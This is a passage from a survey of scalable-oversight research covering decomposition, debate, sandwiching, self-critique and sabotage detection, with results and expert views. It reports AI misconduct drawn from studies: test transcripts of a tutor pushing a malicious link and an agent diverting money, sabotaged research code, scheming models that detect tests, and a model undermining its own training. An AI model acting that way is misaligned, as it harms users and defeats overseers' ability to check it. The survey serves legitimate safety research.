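1. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes.
3. A second expert added quotes to undermine each step.
4. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence.
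5. The claim passed only if every step passed.

At least four people judged each step. For comparison, other judges rated the claim alone, or the claim with quotes but no subclaims:

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy (%) | 55 | 65 | 69 |

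Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Judges using the full trees accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought concluded that judges working this way can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, and that the method was brittle. It did not conclude that the deeper trees worked better than the shallow ones, since the difference was tiny and some judges of the deeper trees saw more text.

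The table also makes the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. For the full trees, a step passed if roughly the lowest estimate from any judge was above 23%. Requiring a median estimate of 75% instead would have scored only 55%.

Taking the lowest estimate probably worked because it offset the judges' lean towards "true". For most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Ought could only find the right correction because it knew which claims were true. An overseer would have to measure the lean on questions with known answers and hope that it stays the same on harder ones.

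Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and adding more judges could help with that. The missing context is harder to fix. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under a more moderate rule, and in eight the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic take on history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes from the review and no quote showed that this evidence was missing.

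The high-school activists were a similar case, because the clues to their age were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and the second expert had only 200 characters to work with. The problem also affected true claims, since a paragraph can make it obvious that a critic liked a film without any one sentence stating it.

Ought expected that larger trees would help, and so would letting the second expert make claims as well as quote, but it hadn't tried either. Its employees also wrote the claims to suit trees of this size, so the results may not carry over to claims that someone else chose.

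### Working without the whole picture

An earlier trial, described by Goldhaber and Evans in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, tested how much people can do when nobody has time to understand the whole problem. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each problem would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes alone. Players started from the notes and code of those before them and passed everything on at the end of their turn.

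The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that no player found in the ten minutes each had.

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that this approach is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. They are right to be cautious, because with an average of 72 minutes spent per problem (48 hours in total), many attempts stopped before a programmer working alone would have been sure to finish. One player recalled that reading the notes sometimes took the whole turn. The turns that went well began with a task that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

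John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, cited this trial in 2022 as confirmation that people are bad at splitting up thinking, which he thought was obvious to anyone who had worked at a company. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions. He argued that businesses have strong reasons to divide hard problems among people who don't need to understand each other's work, but still do it badly. For example, a business owner who wants a contract knows what it should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows the law to write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

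One reader who had worked on many engineering teams agreed, saying that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other. The best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and nobody will see that if one person knows only about the laser and another only about the algorithm. The reader thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would make no progress.

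Wentworth's second argument applies even when everyone in the tree is honest. People pass on the answers that convince them, so a persuasive wrong answer is more likely to get through each layer than an unconvincing correct one. In a very large tree, the answers that reach the top could be extremely persuasive for reasons unrelated to truth. If so, a small bias shared by all the judges would grow with the depth of the tree.

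Several people replied that human organizations are a poor guide to how copies of an AI would work together:

- Wei Dai pointed out that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organizations by the conflicting interests of the people in them, and copies of one helpful assistant wouldn't have conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing, and they still had trouble coordinating.
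- Rohin Shah argued that a team of people has to teach an elaborate working procedure to every member, while a developer has to teach it to a model only once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depends on it, researchers should be testing such procedures on people.
- Shah had also predicted, before anyone played the relay, that ten minutes would be too short. He would have been much more optimistic about turns of 30 minutes.
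- Others noted that some problems clearly do split well, such as manufacturing on a production line. Wentworth agreed, but thought that aligning AI requires nearly every problem along the way to split, so a single one that doesn't could ruin the plan.

Wentworth's objection is strongest against methods like HCH, where people with little time have to work out how to split the problem themselves. It is weaker when an overseer only checks a tree, because the AI that writes the tree can consider the whole problem. But an author who sees the whole problem can still leave out context that a judge needs. The experts in Ought's experiment had read the whole review before they wrote their trees, and the judges still made mistakes because they lacked context.

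### Questioning an unreliable assistant

The judges in Ought's experiment couldn't ask for information they were missing, but Bowman and colleagues let people question an AI assistant freely in an early test of *sandwiching*. In sandwiching, researchers choose a task where a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against experts' judgments or an answer key.

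The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model from 2022. One group used it to answer exam questions in many subjects, and another to answer questions about a 5,000-word story with only five minutes to do so. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and 100 others without it:

| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompt | 65.6 | 66.9 |
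| One person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the assistant, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone. Some of their methods amounted to splitting the question. They asked for specific facts and definitions before they asked for an answer, and they turned each multiple-choice option into a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time. One participant said that starting with the facts "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

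But participants also accepted false claims that sounded confident, since they often knew too little to check them. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions. It was right on 81% of those, so about 16 answers that looked almost certain were wrong. The error rate might be higher in practice, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which methods worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out one participant from each group who did so well alone that the assistant could add little.

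These results are now mainly of historical interest. People could improve on the 2022 assistant because it was poor at arithmetic and long reasoning, and they learned to distrust it on those tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people could add almost nothing even to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of ordinary participants 49.9%. The best method of choosing between the two answers was right 69.3% of the time, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

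People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and it was hard to tell which ones. On transcripts where the task was to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, the model's confidence had no relationship to whether it was right, so asking a person whenever the model was unsure would not target its mistakes. On one of the three sets of transcripts, the model was wrong about 40% of the time and still confident.

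The researchers then tried decomposition on the questions where the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subquestions on average, answered them all, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the ones where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, with the model's own answers on the screen. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The table compares the results with those of people who answered the whole question unaided:

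| Accuracy on the least certain questions (%) | People alone | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up and combine | 45 | 55 |
| Questions about long stories | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Very hard academic questions | 0 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 50 | 8.3 |
| Spotting deception (three sets) | 17, 57 and 100 | 0 on all three |

Averaged over individual answers to all 122 test questions, accuracy was about 26% with subquestions and 28% without, so decomposition didn't help overall.

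The gain on fact-finding is the most convincing. These questions split into separate lookups, people handled nearly half of them, and the result beat the 30% the model scored alone. The gain on stories is weak evidence about human judgment, because people had to answer only about one subquestion in 200 and the final accuracy matched the model's alone. The gain on hard academic questions came from two correct answers.

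On graduate-level science questions, the model sometimes answered every subquestion with at least 90% confidence, sent none to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. The group had only 12 questions, but accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%, or five fewer correct answers.

The worst failure was on deception, though each set had at most ten transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subquestions about gardening, covering weeds, groundcover and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subquestions about things like spreadsheet columns. It answered all of them itself, and none was about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious. In both cases, a person could have judged every subquestion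 correctly and been no closer to knowing whether the AI was being deceptive.

A newer model would probably split questions better, and Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to ask about suspicious behavior. Experts would do better than the study's participants on the science questions. But stronger models make fewer mistakes that an ordinary person could correct, and the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

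### Biases that judges share

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needs social scientists, because methods such as debate depend on how people reason and what biases they have. They suggested that researchers could study this before AI was good enough to argue, by having people play the debaters as well as the judges. The physics debates at OpenAI followed that plan.

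*Confirmation bias* (2025) names two biases likely to matter for oversight: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Researchers had studied both widely in people's use of computers, but seldom in scalable oversight.

Xu and colleagues' other experiment shows automation bias. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, instead of subquestions. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They improved clearly on questions the model had got right, gaining 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could have been chance, and 61% of their answers still followed one of its suggestions. People also tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

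The suggestions therefore improved the average but did little to help people catch the model's mistakes, which is what oversight requires. Averages can hide this problem in any study of assisted judges.

Debate is meant to counter automation bias by giving the judge an opposing case. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on factual claims about COVID-19, where many people already had firm opinions. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single AI. Judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most, by 15.2%. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

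*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to keep human judges, although the previous result might suggest replacing them. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, a difference that would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.028). Judgments that people were highly confident in after the debate were also more reliable. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 that is no evidence of an effect. Even the 57.6% in the main result is far below the 90% that the OpenAI researchers had wanted.

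Judges may also be swayed by how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a planned, preregistered experiment in which 400 people would each judge one debate, to test whether four biases change their verdicts. The debates are designed to exploit anchoring (giving too much weight to the first thing one hears), a tendency to be swayed by jargon, failure to notice fallacies, and a preference for longer answers.

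Even a small effect of this kind could matter a lot in training. If judges slightly favor jargon, a debater that wins more often by using it will learn to use it everywhere. Random mistakes by judges make training slower, but a bias that judges share consistently rewards the same behavior.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about research that AI produces. If developers train a model to produce work that people approve of, training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The remaining mistakes may also differ from the ones humans make. For example, an AI researcher might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name and realize it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

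### Small questions that stay matters of judgment

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answer to each question. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions that have no clear standard for a correct answer and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and include Irving and Pfau, who have worked on debate for years, so their doubts about decomposition deserve some weight.

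Their example is a plan to have AI agents do alignment research. Before deploying a new model, the developers would need to estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. They can't deploy it to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

An overseer could split the assessment into questions about each piece of evidence. Some would be easy, such as whether an experiment's code ran correctly. A harder one would be how much people can learn from an experiment on a model deliberately made deceptive about a different model that might have become deceptive by itself. Experts disagree about questions like that, and splitting them further may only lead to more of the same kind. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the original proposals for amplification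 and debate assumed a person could answer each small question clearly and correctly.

Whole fields have shared a mistaken judgment before. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed, with little evidence, that light needed a medium to travel through, called the aether. They could correct this belief because experiments could prove it wrong. Developers who wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe may not get the chance to correct their mistake.

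Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a question still helps wherever each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if no part is easy. They call it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. The gardening questions show that easier parts aren't enough, because their answers must also settle the original question.

Even if every small judgment is sound, an overseer can combine them badly. Suppose an AI produces ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong.

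Passing many tests can be much weaker evidence of safety if a scheming model might see through all of them. Suppose that a scheming model and a safe one seem equally likely at first, that a safe model passes every test, and that a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance that the model is scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that a scheming model would see through all ten tests, ten passes lower it only to about 9%.

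Someone judging a single paper could be right about everything in it and still miss this problem, because it isn't in any single paper. The judge again lacks context, in this case about how the small questions relate to each other. Even someone who looks at all of them may find the relationship hard to spot, since groups of papers can depend on each other when no two individual papers do. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing oversight protocol handles this well. Debate usually treats a claim as following logically from its subclaims, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities.

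One proposal is to reduce the number of judgments that someone has to combine. An AI would condense a large body of research into a few new results, which people could then study closely. The developers would score the first AI on how well a second AI could use those results to predict the conclusions of the original papers. But the second AI could predict the conclusions of ten papers perfectly even if all ten shared the same mistake, so a good score wouldn't show that the conclusions were true.

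## Place among proposals for scalable oversight

Question decomposition is one of several proposals for scalable oversight. Debate and iterated amplification both build on a tree of questions. Other methods don't break the question into parts, and one of them is intended to work without a judge who understands the answers.

*Recursive reward modeling* splits the evaluation instead of the task. A reward model predicts how people would rate an output, and developers use its ratings to train other models. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that when an output is too hard for people to rate, they should get help from AI assistants trained in the same way on easier tasks. To rate a plan for a public transit system, a person might have one assistant check the cost estimates and another look for safety problems. The AI that writes the plan doesn't need to split its work into parts. But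 if the assistants overlook some kind of mistake, the next reward model will probably learn to overlook it too.

In *recursive self-critique*, the judge reads criticism of an answer, then criticism of that criticism, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the common observation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They expect that checking a critique is likewise easier than writing one, and compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments without going through all the details. The method doesn't require anyone to solve every subproblem, as decomposition does, and it lets the judge reject both sides, which debate does not.

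With *supervision of reasoning steps*, people rate each step of a model's written reasoning as well as, or instead of, its final answer. The model has already divided the work, so nobody has to design a tree. However, a bad step doesn't always mean a bad answer, so a judge who rejects an answer because of one may be wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried debates about math problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that models often reached the correct answer through steps that made no sense. This happened even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorized.

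*Weak-to-strong generalization* means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, mistakes included, in the hope that it learns what the supervisor was trying to teach. OpenAI tested this in 2023 by having a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor, but less accurate than it would have been with correct labels. The danger is that the strong model learns the mistakes too and becomes a human simulator.

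| Method | What the judge sees | What the overseer has to trust | Does it split the task? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question decomposition | Leaf questions and their answers | The split, the leaf judgments and the way they combine | Yes | Grows with the number of leaves |
| Recursive reward modeling | The whole output, with assistants' evaluations | The assistants | Only the evaluation | Training each generation of assistants |
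| Recursive self-critique | Answers and layers of critiques | That each layer is easier to judge than the last | No | About two more answers' worth of work per layer |
| Debate | Arguments, often about one branch | That the opponent can find a flaw and has a reason to point it out | Usually, one branch at a time | Running and training two debaters |
| Supervision of reasoning steps | Each written step | That the answer depends on the steps | The model's own steps do this | A rating for every step |
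| Weak-to-strong generalization | Training examples simple enough to label, even if badly | That the model learns the intended lesson | No | Little labeling, but a lot of testing afterwards |

An overseer can add a consistency check to any of the methods in the table, so the table doesn't list it separately. In a debate, the overseer can compare what different copies of a debater say. A person using assistants can ask one of them the same question in two ways, and someone rating reasoning can look for steps that contradict each other. After weak-to-strong training, the overseer can ask the model related questions whose answers must obey a known rule. An inconsistency is a good reason to withhold approval and look more closely. Agreement isn't enough to approve an answer, because a shared false belief or a consistent lie would also produce it. The overseer still needs one of the methods in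 the table to reach a verdict.

### Debate against simpler methods

Most of the head-to-head experiments test debate, usually against *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the early experiments, the consultant had a 50% chance of having to defend a wrong answer.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from 2024, covers those experiments. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about short stories that the judges couldn't read, though the debaters could show them verified quotes. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

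Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI debaters in 2024. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. With consultancy, a more persuasive AI made the judge less accurate, but this was partly because the AI judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. In a follow-up that year, Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate. Debate was still the only method where stronger arguers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

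Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks and found limited benefits. On questions with no accompanying text, such as graduate-level science questions, debate didn't help a weaker model judge a stronger one. Debate probably helped more in the story experiments because the debaters could quote evidence the judge hadn't seen, while a debate about a science question mostly adds arguments. Many oversight problems are more like the science questions; for example, an overseer can often open every file in a program and still not know whether it works.

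Elasky and colleagues studied this harder situation with models from 2025 and 2026. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model had to judge whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own work. In debate, a second copy of the proposer acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones. It also gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own:

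| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy (%) | Judge did its own checking, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
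| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that alone didn't ensure that debate helped.

In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge find a bug it had missed. The program had to build a tree of $n$ points in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, but the proposed program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with three points the total can't be less than 5, so the program should reject a total of 3. The judge derived the limit for itself, traced that case through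 the program and changed its verdict. Like a good tree of questions, the critic had reduced a question about the whole program to one small enough for the judge to answer.

In another case, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n = 0$. This gave the judge the right leaf question, but the judge answered it incorrectly. Its table of checks included a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and it confidently rejected the objection.

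A single critique worked as well as a full debate. On the three pairs that benefited, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. An overseer checking finished answers could save money by asking for one independent critique instead of a full debate. The experiments don't show whether rebuttals matter in training, where a debater could learn to use them better. Programming problems and puzzles may also need only one layer of splitting, since a single failed test case is enough to reject a solution.

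With the larger Qwen pair, the gain over consultancy shrank but remained significant when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. Their original prompt had encouraged skepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions and made consultancy look worse.

### Looking for sabotage

A more realistic test involves AI safety research that someone may have sabotaged. Auditing Sabotage Bench contains research codebases based on nine AI safety papers. Some codebases are genuine, and others have been subtly altered to give misleading results. People do poorly at telling them apart. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a November research note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), tested whether debate would help an AI judge and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone.

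They had more success with a form of decomposition in which many agents worked in parallel, each investigating one way someone might have sabotaged the research. This beat the lone judge by about 0.09 AUROC, but the difference is within noise, and the work is still in progress.

I still think the result is a reason to try narrow investigations, because they address a failure from the previous section. When GPT-5-mini split up the task of spotting deception, it asked about weeds and spreadsheet columns. An agent with instructions to look for a particular kind of sabotage can't drift away from the question like that. But the agents will look only for the kinds of sabotage on the list, and a capable saboteur would try to think of another.

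The debate result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Elasky and colleagues. They compared debate mainly with consultancy, where the judge hears an argument for only one side, while Yudelson and colleagues compared it with a judge whom nobody was trying to persuade. Sabotaged research also seldom contains evidence as decisive as a failed test case.

A single AI checker is becoming hard to beat at finding ordinary mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI models could find in papers evaluating public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one reached 99% on papers with a single error. The cheapest way of finding half the errors cost about a ninetieth of what it had a year earlier. With so few errors left to find, debate or decomposition could add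 very little on this test. Sabotage is different because the person or model responsible tries to hide it.

Oversight is still expensive at a low price per paper when there is a huge amount to read. During its investigation of the agent swarm, METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise its usage limit, as Hall and Thompson describe. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

### Critiques of critiques

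Wen and colleagues first tested self-critique with people in every role. Thirty-two graduates answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, in five tests of 64 questions each. Other participants then read two of the answers, with the reasoning behind them, and gave their own answers as critiques. At the next stage, people saw the two answers and two of these critiques.

Each stage uses more work than the one before. A critique requires two answers and the critique itself, so it costs about as much as three answers. A critique of critiques costs about as much as five. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took a similar amount of work:

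| Accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Math | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The improvement over one person answering alone is large, but most of it comes from having several attempts at the question. The second layer of critique beat a vote among critiques by at most 4 percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. Participants became more confident with each layer, and on four of the five tests they finished faster than the people who answered from scratch.

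The experiment closest to oversight used questions that were too hard for most of the participants but easier for an AI. People working alone got 43.8% of the math questions and 34.4% of the English questions right. After reading two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, they got 68.8% and 67.2%. That was slightly better than the model's average for a single answer, though people had seen two.

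Adding layers of critique didn't reliably improve accuracy. When people saw critiques as well as answers, accuracy on math rose to 70.3%, then fell to 65.6% when they also saw critiques of those critiques. On English it fell to 64.1%, then rose to 71.9%. Wen and colleagues also tried a smaller model, and the last layer lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and test. Most of these changes amount to only a few questions, and they don't support the hope that judging keeps getting easier as layers are added.

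Models did worse than people when they played every role. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, little better than picking one of the two at random. After two more layers of critique, it was right 52.3% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right answer through critique only 1.1% of the time. The results of Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott suggest that current models are much better critics. But the method still has a problem if every layer builds on the same two answers and both are wrong, since the judge may never see the fact that would reveal the mistake. Decomposing the question involves asking for new facts, which gives at least a chance of finding that one.

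### Whether the methods will work beyond human level

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all relying on some version of scalable oversight, combined with training models to have good character and monitoring them closely for bad behavior. He said that models increasingly help supervise themselves as they get stronger, and that character training is supposed to make them do this well.

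Irving thinks this could work but says nobody has a strong argument that it will. The evidence so far comes from models that are below human level in many ways and were trained on tasks that people can mostly supervise. If developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, he says, it could perhaps supervise the training of all the weaker models with today's methods. Instead, developers have to use weaker models to help supervise stronger ones.

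Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, have disagreed about how well good behavior generalizes since they worked together at OpenAI. As Irving recalls, Amodei thought that a model trained to behave well would continue to do so as it became more capable. Irving trusts generalization less, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions and avoid racist statements, which it did fairly well. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A newer model would be much less likely to make that mistake, but Irving worries about how models will behave in situations their training didn't cover. Weak-to-strong generalization depends on models behaving well in such situations, as does any method that tests a model on questions people can check and then relies on it for questions they can't.

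Irving co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit research organization, in 2026 with colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Its founding statement calls most AI companies' alignment methods reactive, meaning they work in practice but give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution wants to prove that a protocol such as debate would make unsafe behavior unlikely given enough training, under stated assumptions about how training works. It doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but it hopes to bring actual training closer to the conditions assumed in the proofs.

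Its researchers also want to find out whether training can produce the honest strategies that the proofs describe. Irving hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Resolution's founders say that all of their research bets could fail.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists what else debate would need. Developers would have to know that training had explored enough of the model's possible behavior, solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and get good judgments from people. The sketch argues that training would then reward the right behavior, and that if developers also kept training the model while it was in use, it would behave well enough for low-stakes work, where no single mistake is a disaster.

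A co-author of the sketch, who posts online as marie db, considers the low-stakes part its weakest because a model might interfere with its own continued training or persuade people to abandon the safeguards. The co-author is also unsure whether debaters would learn to be honest instead of subtly manipulative, but expects debate to be important for catching subtle research sabotage. Yudelson and colleagues' results are a discouraging early sign for that use.

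According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, even reliably truthful answers wouldn't be enough to align an AI. An overseer can judge whether an AI followed an instruction, but the person who gave the instruction may have wanted something else, or may be mistaken about what they want. Splitting the question doesn't remove this difficulty. If a city asks which transit design costs less when it should have asked which one people would ride, the answer can be useless even if every leaf of the tree is correct.

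Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic than Irving. The two debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is an edited record of the debate. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expects "superalignment", or aligning superintelligent AI, to be beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement. A proof that some protocol works wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about institutions, because developers would still have to use the protocol correctly and stop if its assumptions failed.

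Paul Christiano, who helped to invent both amplification and debate, falls somewhere between these views. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he says that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better graders, and fixes for the ways models game them, to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will find a solution themselves. People would then have to decide, probably with help from other AIs, whether to trust the alignment research that AIs had produced.
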